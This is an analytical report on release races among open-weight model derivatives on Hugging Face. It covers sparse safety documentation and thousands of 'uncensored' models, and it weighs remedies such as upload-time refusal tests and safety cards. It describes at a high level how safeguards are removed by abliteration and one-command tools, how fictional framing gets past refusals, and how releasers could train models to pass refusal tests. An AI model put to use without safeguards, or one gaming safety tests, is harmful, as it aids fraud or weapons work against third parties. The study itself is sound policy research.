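Prolific releasers were also less likely to document risks. Among leaderboard entrants, the odds of documenting them halved with each standard deviation increase in the number of models a releaser had published. In the race model by Bobtcheff and colleagues, the faster competitor takes more care because its rivals are less of a threat. If prolific releasers are also fast ones, the pattern on the hub is the opposite. Prolific releasers may have less time for each model, or may publish many minor variants that don't seem to need their own model cards.

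### Larger and smaller families

If crowding suppressed safety testing, one might expect less safety documentation in larger families. Han and Takahashi didn't study this, but they published the counts needed to check it for six base models.

| Base model | Fine-tunes and adapters | Cards documenting safety | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 132 | 12 | 9.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 324 | 36 | 11.1% |
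| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 549 | 10 | 1.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 562 | 41 | 7.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1,253 | 60 | 4.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3,353 | 324 | 9.7% |

Safety testing rates show no clear relationship to family size. The largest family has one of the highest rates. The DeepSeek and Qwen3-1.7B families are almost the same size, but their rates differ by a factor of four, so the total number of derivatives doesn't explain that difference.

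This comparison is crude. A large family may have grown slowly, so few releasers may have faced many rivals in the same week. Popular base models may also attract more professional releasers, whose better model cards could hide a harmful effect of crowding. The counts include intentions and measures of any kind, so they could stay the same even if releasers ran fewer tests.

Even if races strongly reduced safety testing, they would leave most of the gap in testing unexplained. Suppose that 8% of derivatives now come with some safety documentation, and that without races the share would double to 16%. The other 84% would still have none.

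## Derivatives released with their safeguards removed

Developers on Hugging Face advertise thousands of derivatives as models that won't refuse a request. They removed the base model's safeguards on purpose, and many put a word such as "uncensored" in the model's name so that users can find it. Removing safeguards is an extra step, so developers don't do it to save time.

### Shortcut or product

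In the race models, fear of a rival makes people cut short work that would have improved the result. For users who want a model that never refuses, every remaining refusal is a defect, so quality, Q, in the stopping condition includes how thoroughly the safeguards are removed. Q falls as the number of rivals rises. People racing to release stripped models should therefore leave more of the safeguards in place than they would if they had more time.

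Rivals would also bring the first stripped version out sooner and give users more versions to choose from, and a race can affect how well those versions work. But the reason for making stripped models at all has to come from what users want or what releasers believe in.

Removing safeguards no longer takes long. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), a reprinted Financial Times investigation, describes reporters using a publicly available tool to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes. With ten rivals, a winner-takes-all prize and the made-up rates from the earlier example, a ten-minute delay reduces a releaser's expected reward by about 0.7%. A releaser who thought that removing the safeguards would attract even a few more users would remove them with or without a race.

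Researchers usually find stripped models by the words releasers use to advertise them, so their counts leave out most fine-tunes that lost their safeguards by accident.

### How many stripped models there are

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) is the most detailed count of these derivatives. It covers models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. 10a Labs searched for 55 keywords, including Chinese and Japanese terms, and checked everything 15 prolific producers had published, which yielded 17,727 candidates. GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, then sorted them and rejected 30% as false matches.

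That left 12,360 entries. Of these, 3,471 were originals, meaning the producer had removed the safeguards, and 8,164 were compressed copies of stripped models. The rest were 547 merges and 178 datasets.

Nobody checked GPT-5's sorting against human judgement, so its error rate is unknown. The search would miss a model whose name and description didn't indicate that its safeguards had been removed, and it did not cover other hubs. It counted pages on the hub, so it would count the same weights twice if a producer uploaded them twice.

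Other researchers and journalists have used different definitions. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched for text models that matched any keyword on a list. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, started from about 1,200 known examples and found others through the links between models and training data. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report, gave the number of models made with one popular removal method. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted models with certain tags.

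| Source | What it counts | Date of count | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Models without safeguards, including base models that never had any | Published August 2025 | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | Text models matching keywords | September 2025 | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | Originals, copies, merges and datasets | March 2026 | 12,360 |
| WYSU | One method of removal | May 2026 | Over 6,000 |
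| Stokel-Walker | Three tags | July 2026 | Over 6,500 |

These numbers can't be combined into a trend. Lin and colleagues' total includes the original Mistral 7B, an unmodified base model with over 19 million downloads. Sokhansanj's keywords include "roleplay", which a releaser might use for a model that still refuses harmful requests. WYSU does use comparable counts, and its figure is up from about 600 in 2024. But the removal method it tracks was new then, so the tenfold rise in its use probably overstates the overall growth in models with their safeguards removed.

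Models with their safeguards removed are a small share of those on Hugging Face under any of these definitions. The 8,608 that Sokhansanj identified made up about 0.4% of all models on the site at the time. Together they had 43.1 million downloads, only slightly more than one popular Qwen model.

### Whether the safeguards are gone

A name like "uncensored" is only a claim, so Sokhansanj tested 20 of the modified models and five unmodified ones on 50 unsafe requests. On average, the modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. (10a Labs cites 74.1%, from an earlier version of the paper.) GPT-5 judged the answers, and its judgements about compliance matched Sokhansanj's own on 99.7% of a sample of 300.

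One small unmodified model from DeepSeek complied with 39% of the requests. Without it, the average for unmodified models would be about 14% and the gap slightly wider. The sample of 20 modified models favoured large and recent ones from each family, but a difference of 60 percentage points leaves little doubt that most of them worked as advertised. Size made no consistent difference, and some models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as others with 70 billion.

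### Who wants stripped models

Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026), in *Open AI in the Wild*, analysed 134 posts and 2,270 comments from a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own computers. The posts date from March 2023 to January 2025. Members chose open models partly to avoid what they called censorship, and also for privacy, reliability and the chance to experiment. The study doesn't measure how common each reason was.

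People also build products on these models. Lin and colleagues identified 52 web applications that relied on models without safeguards, for uses such as erotic role-play, unrestricted chat and help with hacking. One reportedly had over 14,000 active users, many paying $19.99 a month. 10a Labs describes a company that commissioned a model with its safeguards removed from a well-known producer and sells access to it. Other accounts then published 73 repackaged copies of that model.

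10a Labs also found 1,643 software projects that used or recommended stripped models. About 37% were general chatbots, and 16% were cybersecurity tools. It classified a quarter of the projects as openly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. People WYSU interviewed mentioned legitimate uses, such as cybersecurity research and police simulations of terrorist attacks.

Some producers have political motives. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool that automatically removes safeguards, told NPR that a very few companies decide what is acceptable, and that this creates a "stifling intellectual climate". Someone with this motive might remove safeguards even if nobody else was doing so and few people downloaded the result.

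Releasers' advertising also suggests that the removal of safeguards is what they are offering users. Stokel-Walker found a releaser who claimed that a version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese language model, refused only 7.5% of harmful requests in the releaser's own tests. The company that commissioned a stripped model advertised a refusal rate of 2.2%. Because a low refusal rate helps attract users, these releasers run much the same test that most others seem to skip. If they have time to run it, lack of time is probably not why the others don't.

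### What happened when removal became easier

In late 2025, Weidmann released a tool that removes a model's safeguards with a single command. Producers had published about 89 original stripped models a month over the previous 22 months, according to 10a Labs. They published about 338 a month over the next four and a half months. The number of accounts that had ever produced one rose from roughly 640 to over 1,055.

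The tool's share of production suggests that lower cost caused much of this increase. 10a Labs found no models made with it in October 2025 and 132 in November, 55.5% of that month's originals. Its users were also more likely to publish again. About half published only one model, compared with roughly 70% of producers who used fine-tuning.

Other explanations for the increase are less convincing:

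- **Growth of the hub.** Hugging Face as a whole did not speed up. After deletions, it gained roughly 90,000 models a month in spring 2025 and about 76,000 a month in the first seven months of 2026.
- **Deleted models.** 10a Labs could count only models that were still online, so it probably missed some older ones. But producers would have had to delete about three quarters of their earlier models to account for the whole difference.
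- **An existing trend.** An average over 22 months hides any growth that was already under way. Sokhansanj found that growth sped up in late 2024 but seemed to slow by the summer of 2025, so a trend alone is unlikely to explain the jump.
- **Better labelling.** Producers often tag a model with the tool's name, which makes it easier to find. This could account for some of the increase, but 10a Labs also searched for many general terms that producers were using before.

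The tool doesn't seem to explain all the growth. It accounted for 54% of originals in early 2026, which would leave about 155 a month made in other ways, up from 89. But 38% of all the originals that 10a Labs counted had no label naming a specific tool or technique, so the new tool may have produced some of those 155.

A race to be first to release derivatives of new base models does not explain some of this activity well. One producer used the tool on 72 families of base models in 79 days. Few developers release notable new models at that rate, so many of these base models were probably already old.

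Demand may have been growing before removal became easier. New software projects using stripped models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The rise began to accelerate in mid-2025, months before the tool appeared. 10a Labs links this to a separate distribution site that made stripped models easy to install. If so, easier access increased their use, just as the tool later increased their production.

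There may still have been a race. A method that needs fewer resources lets more people compete, and the tool could have made races more intense, as *Researcher's Dilemma* would predict. But in that case the race would result from the lower resource requirements, and stripped models would have become more common even without the race.

### Copies made on request

Three redistributors made 52% of the compressed copies that 10a Labs counted. The largest, with 2,905 copies, takes requests from the public and has had about 3,000 discussions with users about them. Another chose models whose names or descriptions contained words associated with safeguard removal. The third has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, including 364 with their safeguards removed, which it does not seem to have sought out.

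10a Labs concludes that some redistributors respond to users' requests rather than to the release of new models. This counts against a pure race for priority, since someone racing wouldn't wait to be asked. But the evidence isn't strong, because a user can file a request an hour after a model comes out, and 10a Labs doesn't report how long redistributors took to publish their copies.

The few large redistributors mostly repackage models whose safeguards others have removed. Only 24% of the producers, who removed the safeguards, also published compressed copies. The large redistributors' lead may also discourage newcomers, as in the patent race that Fudenberg and colleagues modelled.

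Downloads are even more concentrated than copies. Sokhansanj found that five accounts received 60.6% of downloads of modified models, and twenty accounts received 85.8%. The paper's abstract attributes the 60% to the top 5% of accounts, but that would be about 65 accounts, and the top twenty alone received far more than that share.

A known name seems to help a producer's models spread. Other people made about 1,800 compressed copies of one account's 192 originals, or more than nine per original, compared with an average of about two for everyone else's. The account may have earned this following by being early or by being reliable, but the totals don't show which.

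### Signs of a race

Weidmann told the Financial Times that he removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release in 2026. This is his own account, and The Irish Times doesn't say whether he published the modified model then. His mentioning the time suggests that speed carries some prestige, or at least advertises the tool.

A case from November 2026 has clearer dates. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) dates the release of the weights for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a large Chinese model, to 4 November. By 11 November, a week later, Stokel-Walker had found a releaser advertising an "unrestricted" version on Hugging Face.

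Several releasers also offer versions of the same base model with its safeguards removed. Stokel-Walker found such versions of GLM-5.3 from two accounts, one of which had made at least two versions. A user who only wants the model to stop refusing might find them interchangeable, which is one of the conditions for a priority race.

Sokhansanj noticed that the number of modified models tended to jump after major base models came out, and took this as a sign that people had established ways of adapting new models quickly. The comparison is informal and puts the release of Qwen2 in mid-2023, a year too early. The apparent slowdown in modified models in the summer of 2025, when fewer notable base models came out, fits the same pattern.

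But producers would turn to new base models even without a race, because users want versions of the best available models without safeguards. For the same reason, producers moved from one model family to another as better models appeared. Qwen's share of Sokhansanj's collection rose from 16.6% before March 2025 to 32.1% afterwards.

Liu and colleagues did not analyze models with their safeguards removed separately when they measured the advantage of early release. Researchers could look for a race by comparing earlier and later stripped versions of the same base model. If haste affects quality, the earliest versions should refuse more often and have more faults, especially when many producers were working on the same model.

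### Faults in the finished product

Models stripped of their safeguards have faults that their users would not want. In Sokhansanj's tests, about 3% of the modified models' responses were errors or nonsense, while the unmodified models produced none.

Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, looked for less obvious side effects of abliteration, a common name for removing refusals by editing a model's weights. Fafuła compared two base models with abliterated versions from a single producer. Each model used the same information to predict whether Polish shares would rise or fall, a task that neither base model ever refused. Across 21,600 predictions, the abliterated versions predicted a rise more often than their base models, by 12.2 percentage points in one family and 7.4 in the other. None of the models predicted prices well.

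Removing the safeguards also changed the models' stated confidence, raising it in one family and lowering it in the other. A releaser who tested only for refusals would have missed all of these changes. More time might not have helped, since the changes appear to come from the removal itself.

Haste is a more plausible cause of another fault that Fafuła found. One stripped model came with an outdated template, the file that arranges a user's messages in the form the model expects. The template garbled the instructions in Fafuła's test, so Fafuła had to discard the results and start again with the correct file. A producer who copied the developer's files soon after release and never updated them could easily have ended up with an old template, but so could one who was careless and not in a hurry.

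## Where recognition differs from exclusive rights

A patent lets its holder stop everyone else from using an invention. The first person to release a derivative gets no such right, so rivals can still publish their own versions later and users can switch to them. This should make a race on a hub less intense than a race for a patent, but other differences have the opposite effect.

| In a typical patent race | On a model hub | Pressure to release early |
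|---|---|---|
| Only the first to file gets the rights | Later releasers still get likes and downloads | Weaker |
| The race ends with the first filing | Later releasers can keep improving their versions | Weaker |
| Rivals make the same thing | Many derivatives suit different machines or uses | Weaker |
| A firm's reputation plays no part | Frequent releasers can lose followers | Weaker, for faults that users notice |
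| Firms finish improving before they file | Releasers can upload corrected versions | Stronger |
| Research is slow and expensive | Many people can make a derivative in hours | Stronger |
| Breakthroughs come at random times | Everyone can start when the base model appears | Stronger |
| A better invention earns the winner more | Safety mostly benefits people who aren't users | Less reason to test, even without rivals |

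### What a later releaser keeps

The earlier example with made-up numbers can show how much shared credit matters. In the table, the number of rivals stays at ten and only the loser's share, s, changes.

| Loser's share (s) | Days of maturation (T) | Quality at release (Q) | Expected reward lost by waiting for a six-hour test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.33 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.50 | 11% |
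| 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.70 | 5% |
| 0.95 | 4.5 | 0.89 | 1% |
| 1 | 7.9 | 0.98 | 0.2% |

If losers keep 80% of the reward, the wait before release is three times as long as in a winner-take-all race, and quality is more than twice as high. Scooped structural biologists kept close to that share of citations. With losers keeping 80%, ten rivals create the same pressure as two rivals in a race where losers get nothing.

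The example may overstate the pressure, because it assumes the race ends for everyone once somebody releases. On a hub, a releaser who has lost can keep working. Suppose that only first place brings a bonus, and that a releaser who loses can take as long as they like and still earn 80% of what the finished version would have earned by winning. With ten rivals, the wait then rises to 3.5 days and quality to 0.83. A releaser who won with a hurried derivative at 2.4 days would earn slightly less than if they had finished it and come second.

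If hubs work like this, later versions of the same derivative should tend to be better than the first. This comparison isn't possible for a patent race, which has no later versions.

### Different machines and different uses

Two derivatives of the same base model may hardly compete. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) lists 14 labels that people on the hub use for different kinds of derivative. A fine-tune may be excellent in its own field and poor outside it. A distilled model, a small model trained to imitate a larger one, may run faster but make more mistakes.

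Compressed copies look more alike, but they vary a lot in size. Unsloth's *Qwen3.5 GGUF Benchmarks* (2026) compares 29 copies of one 35-billion-parameter Qwen model from five redistributors. The smallest takes up 8 gigabytes and the largest 36, so someone with a modest home computer won't choose the largest even if it is released first.

This variety reduces the number of real rivals, N. If only one of a releaser's ten rivals serves the same users, the wait in the example is 3.4 days even when the winner takes everything. Liu and colleagues' measure of crowding doesn't account for these differences, so it probably overstates how many rivals each releaser has.

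But the large redistributors publish a range of sizes. Unsloth made 14 of the 29 copies, and another account, bartowski, made eight. A user who wanted a file of around 16 gigabytes could choose from three accounts. Variety therefore protects the maker of an unusual fine-tune much more than it protects a redistributor.

### Reputation as a reward

Few people pay for derivatives, so the people who release them are in much the same position as programmers who write free software. Economists explain that unpaid work partly as signalling, because good public work can bring respect from other programmers, job offers and access to investors. Between 1998 and 2002, a higher rank in the project behind the Apache web server was associated with 13% to 27% higher wages, but making more contributions was not. Apache awards rank on merit, so employers seem to have rewarded the quality of programmers' contributions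 more than the number.

The theory predicts that people will work harder when the right audience can see the results and when the results depend on effort and reveal talent. The results of safety testing are hard to see, because a derivative that refuses harmful requests looks the same whether or not its releaser tested it. Open-source programmers also have weaker reasons to do other unglamorous work, such as making software easy for beginners.

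Where people can judge quality, however, popularity may make releasers more careful. A large audience will examine a derivative of a famous base model, so a good one earns its releasers more respect. Race models omit this effect. But the effect could also lead releasers to improve speed and accuracy while neglecting safety.

Frequent releasers also have more to lose. Suppose an untested derivative has a 5% chance of a serious fault, and users would notice one such fault in ten. With ten rivals and a loser's share of 0.8, a six-hour test that would catch the fault is worth the wait only if the releaser would lose more from exposure than nine times what it gains from one derivative. If users noticed half of these faults, a loss of about twice that gain would be enough.

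An account with hundreds of popular models could easily lose that much, but a hobbyist with one model could not. Many open-source contributors are more like the hobbyist. Across 3,149 projects around the year 2000, more than three quarters of the nearly 13,000 contributors had contributed only once.

Reputation can also reward people who arrive late. In *Phi-4 Bug Fixes by Unsloth*, Willison credits Daniel and Michael Han of Unsloth with finding faults in Microsoft's release of its Phi-4 model, including one in the tokeniser and another in the chat template. The Hans published corrected compressed copies and won praise for them, though Microsoft had released the model first. In a patent race, they would have gained nothing by improving the winner's work unless the winner agreed to license it.

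### Releasing first and correcting later

Reflection 70B, a fine-tune of Llama 3.1, is a clear case of a derivative that was released in a hurry and then uploaded again. Its makers admitted launching it without enough testing. New weights were on Hugging Face within days of Matt Shumer's announcement. According to The Decoder (2024), they did much worse in tests than a version Shumer had let selected people use privately. VentureBeat reported that about a month after the launch, Sahil Chaudhary published the weights again, along with the training data and the code for training and testing.

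By then many developers no longer trusted the project. Some had accused its makers of fraud, partly because the online version sometimes seemed to pass on answers from Anthropic's Claude, which Chaudhary denied. When leafspark, a Hugging Face user, asked a redistributor to repackage the new release, the redistributor refused, suspecting it had the same problems. It also already had a model with exactly that name, made from the original release. So the redistributor's account then offered copies of the faulty version but not of the corrected one.

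Unsloth had a much better experience with Qwen3.5. It uploaded compressed copies of the model in late February 2026, and some users soon complained that a popular four-bit copy was faulty. Daniel Han replied that only this copy had scored slightly worse and the others were fine. On 27 February, Unsloth replaced the files and removed the MXFP4 number format from three of them, after its own tests showed that the format damaged many parts of the model.

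On 5 March, Unsloth asked users to download four of the models again because it had improved its method. In its comparison, the largest difference between the four-bit copy's predictions and the original's fell by 51%, while the file grew by 8%. For the two-bit copy, that difference fell by only 1%. The case shows how quickly a redistributor can make repairs, but not why they were necessary, since Unsloth did not say it had hurried the first batch.

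Some faults affect many releasers at once. After the standard conversion software was corrected in 2024, concedo warned in *May need reconversion* that people might have to remake every compressed copy of Llama 3. The software for running these copies displayed a warning in capital letters when it loaded an old one. This prompted smcleod to ask a redistributor, in *Have these quants had their pre-tokenizer fixed?*, whether its copies were still faulty.

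In each of these cases, someone noticed the fault in normal use or the software flagged it. But a derivative that complies with dangerous requests causes most of its users no trouble, and no warning appears when they load it. A releaser who would gladly fix weak safeguards may therefore never learn that they are weak.

*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006) presents an economic model of a firm that chooses when to release a program and how much to spend on fixing it afterwards. Writing a fix takes the same amount of work however many people use the program. A five-hour fix takes half an hour of work per user if there are ten users, but less than two seconds per user if there are ten thousand. A firm that expects a large market therefore has good reason to release a program early and fix it later.

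In the model, a monopolist releases software later and with fewer bugs than would be best for society, presumably because it keeps only part of what users gain from having the software sooner. In a 2003 version, Arora and colleagues added a competitor. The firm with the more valuable product then enters the market earlier than a monopolist would and with more bugs, but it also spends more on fixing them.

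This is a serious argument against treating every untested release as a loss. People who got a slightly inaccurate copy of Qwen3.5 in February and a better one in March may well have been better off than if they had waited until March for any copy. Competition may also affect repairs. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) found that competition affects how long vendors take to fix a flaw they share. Redistributors often share flaws, and the first to repair one could win users from the others.

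The argument is much weaker for safeguards, because repairs help only when they reach people, and users often ignore them. Microsoft fixed a flaw in Windows in March 2017, yet two months later the WannaCry ransomware used it to attack over 200,000 computers. Replacing a compressed copy of Qwen3.5 means downloading about 20 gigabytes again, and anyone who wants a model without safeguards will keep the faulty version. Other accounts may also have repackaged that version before the repair comes out.

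The harm from a fault also falls on different people. *Patching the Cloud*, a paper on when to release software, contrasts hosted software, where the vendor bears more of the cost of defects, with software that customers run themselves. Users run most derivatives themselves, and when one helps somebody commit fraud or build a weapon, the victims may never have heard of it. Neither the releaser nor the user has much reason to consider that harm. Being able to fix a derivative later then makes an early release more tempting but does little to limit the damage.

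### Cheap entry and a common starting point

Bergstrom, Foster and Song (2016), in *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems*, modelled scientists who first decide whether to join a race. In one example, Alice, Bob and Carol, in descending order of ability, consider a problem worth 20 to whoever solves it first. Joining costs each of them 4, for learning techniques or buying equipment. If Alice and Bob join, Carol would lose by joining too, so she stays out. If joining cost only 1, all three could expect to gain from it.

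Entering a race on a model hub takes few resources, at least for compressed copies and small adapters, so a popular base model can attract far more competitors than a protein or a drug can.

The rivals are also fast, which can cancel out the benefit of shared credit. If the ten rivals in the example take an average of two days instead of ten to get a working version, the wait at a loser's share of 0.8 falls from 2.4 days to 0.8 days, the same as when the winner took everything.

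A common starting point adds to the pressure to release early. Hill and Stein's equation for when to publish includes Δ, the longest gap that a scientist thinks could separate the two teams' starts. With one certain rival, the same growth in quality as before and a loser's share of 0.8, a releaser waits 3.3 days if Δ is a day, but only 0.8 days again if Δ is 2 hours and 40 minutes. The wait approaches zero as Δ does, as long as the loser gets less than an equal share of the credit.

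That result depends on the loser's share being the same whether the loser is a minute late or a month late. This assumption is reasonable for patents. Bell got the telephone patent even though Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day. On a model hub, somebody who publishes an hour after a rival probably loses very little. If the reward declines gradually with delay and does not drop when a rival releases, developers gain much less from being just ahead.

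Hubs do share one feature with first-to-file patent systems. A hub records when a releaser uploads a model, and there is no court where someone can prove they had a working copy earlier. Until 2013, an American firm that could prove in court when it made its invention had less to fear from a rival who filed first. Hopenhayn and Squintani expected that year's switch to first-to-file to increase fear of pre-emption.

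The Kaitchup's *Lessons from GGUF Evaluations*, a specialist's newsletter article about testing compressed models, describes a race among redistributors to be first to publish copies in GGUF, a file format popular for home use. Early copies get many downloads, and programs that run GGUF files then promote them. According to the article, redistributors therefore have little incentive to run slow, expensive benchmarks before publishing.

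This is the most direct description of a race reducing testing on a hub, but it concerns tests of general performance, not safety. It is also one evaluator's impression and gives no figures for how much the first copy gains. Some redistributors do publish careful tests, such as Unsloth's detailed comparison with its rivals, but Unsloth published those results after the first upload.

### If only one derivative gets noticed

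Someone could object that a loser's share of 0.8 is far too high. A few models get nearly all the downloads, so a releaser who comes second may have no users despite having the right to compete.

Concentration alone does not determine the loser's share, however. Suppose eleven people release similar derivatives and one of them gets all the attention. If release order has no effect on who wins, a late releaser has the same chance as an early one, and s is 1. If the first releaser is twice as likely to win as each of the others, s is 0.5. It is zero only if the first always wins. Citations in science are also concentrated in a few papers, yet scooped papers do almost as well as the winners on average.

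So the objection holds only if being early decides who becomes popular. Timing seems to matter, but probably not that much. In the regression by Liu and colleagues, timing, crowding and downloads together explain about a third of the variation in likes, and downloads probably account for much of that third. The remaining variation could reflect a releaser's name, the quality of the derivative or luck.

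The objection is more convincing for compressed copies. If programs for home computers recommend whichever copy appeared first, a lead of a few hours could bring months of downloads. Visible download counts can widen that lead, because users may take a high count as a sign of quality. The loser's share might then be well below 0.8 for redistributors, even if it is not for the makers of fine-tunes.

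### Measuring the loser's share

Compressed copies would also be the easiest derivatives to study, because researchers can measure how closely each one matches the original. Unsloth's comparison includes three copies with the same four-bit label from different redistributors. On average, the predictions of Unsloth's and bartowski's copies differed from the original's by almost the same amount (0.0192 and 0.0182, on a scale where zero means identical). The third copy's predictions differed about half as much, but it was larger. The first two would make a good pair for comparing downloads, because they are similar in quality.

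Researchers would need many such pairs and a daily record of each copy's downloads and likes. They would also have to separate the effect of coming first from that of a well-known name, which they could do by using the time of release. If a Chinese developer releases a model while a European redistributor is asleep, an American rival has a head start unrelated to quality or fame. Researchers could then get a fairly clean estimate of s by comparing how the same two accounts do when the release time favours one or the other.

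An estimate of what releasers lose by coming second should include more than one derivative's downloads. Scientists who were scooped also got fewer citations to their later work, and a redistributor who keeps coming second might similarly lose followers. Researchers should also ask releasers what they expect to lose, since releasers may be as pessimistic about coming second as structural biologists are about being scooped.

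### Patent race or scientific priority

Scientific priority is a better model for most derivatives than exclusive rights. Releasers compete for recognition, later ones still get some of it, and a good reputation lasts beyond a single release. This comparison rests more on evidence about how science rewards people than on the simplest models of it, because in the basic race that Bergstrom and colleagues describe, losing scientists get nothing, just like losing firms in many patent models.

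In Bergstrom and colleagues' fuller model, scientists can also earn credit by publishing partial results, as people can on hubs. This may speed up progress because others can build on what is already public, but they show that it can also slow progress, since some scientists may drop out once somebody has claimed the credit for the easy part. A rough first copy of a new model could have the same effect on a hub by discouraging someone who would have made a careful one.

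Releasers can correct mistakes far more easily than most scientists can. *Sell First, Fix Later* is therefore more useful than either kind of race for understanding faults that users will notice and report, though it is a poor guide to missing safeguards.

Compressed copies are the most likely exception, because some redistributors may gain a lasting advantage from being first. A winner-take-all model could fit them better, but only if a copy released a few hours late loses most of its downloads.

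## Remedies that depend on the cause

Safety testing may be rare because releasers are racing or because nobody rewards them for testing. Safeguards may be missing because users want them removed. A remedy for one of these causes can be useless against another. For example, increasing the rewards for releasing second won't persuade anyone to run a test that nobody values.

| Cause | What would help | Examples |
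|---|---|---|
| A race | Make it less costly to release later | Protection for scooped papers, early access to base models, rankings that ignore release dates |
| No reward for testing | Publish test results or run the tests automatically | Checks at upload, safety cards |
| Demand for models without safeguards | Limit distribution or make the base model less dangerous | Hub content rules, filtered training data |

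### Making second place worth more

Some scientific journals protect researchers who lose a race. Since 2018, *PLOS Biology* has considered papers submitted up to six months after a rival published the same finding. Hill and Stein found that losing papers received 21% fewer citations than winning papers overall, but only 4% fewer when both appeared in the same journal. If every journal ignored who came first and the penalty fell to 4%, the fear-of-pre-emption term in their equation would shrink by about five sixths for a scientist certain to have a rival.

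That estimate is optimistic. One journal can't bind the others, and scientists who overestimate the penalty may keep hurrying. Nobody appears to have measured whether the policy makes biologists more careful.

Model hubs have no editors, and they have no patents to weaken, a remedy Hopenhayn and Squintani considered for seeds. The newsletter The Kaitchup describes programs for home computers that promote early compressed copies of models. The programs' makers could instead wait a few days after a base model comes out, then recommend the copy that best matches the original. This would raise the loser's share for redistributors, who seem the most likely to be racing. Impatient users could still download an early copy.

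Hubs could also rank models in ways that don't favour new ones. Hugging Face's first Open LLM Leaderboard did this by ranking models on accuracy, though it gave developers no reason to test safety.

A ranking by total likes has the opposite bias. It favors older models, which have had longer to collect likes. Famous new models can still rank highly. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026), Qwen3.8-27B reached first place among Hugging Face's most-liked models in September 2026, after gaining over 13,000 likes in a month. Few derivatives could gain likes that quickly, so a hub that stopped promoting new models would probably make good new derivatives harder to find.

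### Early access for redistributors

Redistributors have little time to test compressed copies because they all receive the base model at the same moment. A developer could send several of them the weights a week early, on condition that nobody publishes before the launch. News organisations often accept embargoes of this kind. In the earlier example with made-up rates, a day-long test reduces the expected reward of a releaser with ten rivals by 64%. The same test during an embargo would not reduce the reward, because no rival could publish sooner.

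OpenAI did something similar in August 2025 with gpt-oss, its open-weight model. Before the launch, it worked with the makers of Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp, three popular programs for running models locally, so that people could use gpt-oss on their own computers on release day. OpenAI also published the weights in a four-bit format, which gave redistributors less reason to race. It is unknown whether any of the partners used the extra time to test refusals.

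Early access also makes leaks more likely. In January 2024, a compressed copy of an unreleased model from the French company Mistral appeared on Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive said an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it.

Another objection is that choosing a few partners would strengthen redistributors who already dominate, while hobbyists would start a week behind. The developer could admit anyone who agrees to publish test results, but a longer list makes a leak more likely. If partners didn't have to publish test results, they might spend the whole week on speed and accuracy.

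### Automatic checks at upload

Structural biologists already have automatic checks. Since 2013, the Protein Data Bank has run standard tests on new crystal structures when scientists deposit them and put the results in a validation report. The report compares each structure with others in the archive, using measures such as R-free. Scientists can run the same tests on a public server before depositing. Many journals ask for the report when scientists submit a paper, and the data bank publishes it alongside the structure.

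*Validation of Structures in the Protein Data Bank* (Gore et al., 2017) reported that the geometric quality of protein structures had improved over the previous decade. Much of that decade came before the reports, so better software and other changes probably explain some of the improvement. A better test of the reports' effect would be whether the quality gap between important and obscure proteins narrowed after 2013, particularly among ordinary laboratories.

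A hub could run a refusal test on each new derivative in the same way. This would help whether the cause is a race or a lack of reward, since the releaser would not have to run the test or decide whether to run it. It would also remove most of the loss from waiting. With ten rivals and a winner-take-all prize, a releaser who spends 104 minutes on tests loses about 7% of the expected reward under the made-up rates. If every rival had to wait the same 104 minutes, each would lose only 0.07%, because the order of release would stay the same.

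The hub's bill would depend on how many models it tested. The table uses the earlier estimate of $14 for three safety tests on a small language model and the 27,000 models a week that Hugging Face was receiving in spring 2025.

| Models tested | Number a week | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| All new models | 27,000 | $20 million |
| The 14.4% that reach 200 downloads | 3,900 | $2.8 million |
| The 1.5% that account for almost all downloads | 405 | $0.3 million |

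These are rough figures. Large models cost much more to test, many uploads aren't language models at all, and releasers often upload corrected versions that would need testing again. The hub also can't predict which models will become popular. It could test only the models that reach 200 downloads. The first 200 downloaders would then have no test result, but the many hobby projects that almost nobody uses wouldn't need testing.

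Hugging Face already checks automatically for malicious code. According to Australia's eSafety Commissioner, it partners with the company Protect AI, which scans models and lets users see the results before they download. The checks are imperfect. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that an outside researcher scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories in November 2026 and found five malicious ones, which people had downloaded 2,428 times. The scan shows that even an outsider can check every file. Refusal tests need far more computing, because someone has to run each model and judge its answers.

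A standard refusal test would also miss a lot. Releasers could train a model on the published prompts until it passed, and a model that refuses a direct request may comply when a user frames it as fiction. The test would need harmless prompts too, or a model could score well by refusing everything. Even then, the test would not show whether a model had gained dangerous abilities.

The comparison with protein structures also fails because biologists don't want bad validation reports, while some releasers want a low refusal score and already advertise one. If a hub published these scores, users looking for a model stripped of its safeguards could sort by them. Hiding low-scoring models from ordinary search results would prevent this, but it would also make them harder for researchers who study how safeguards fail to find.

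### Safety cards

Chae and colleagues, who found that model cards often contain only general warnings, propose a separate safety card. The releaser would state which models the derivative came from, including any that supplied its training data, and what safety training it has had. The releaser would also describe how the derivative responds to direct requests for harmful help, to the same requests reworded or presented as role-play, and to users who escalate over several messages.

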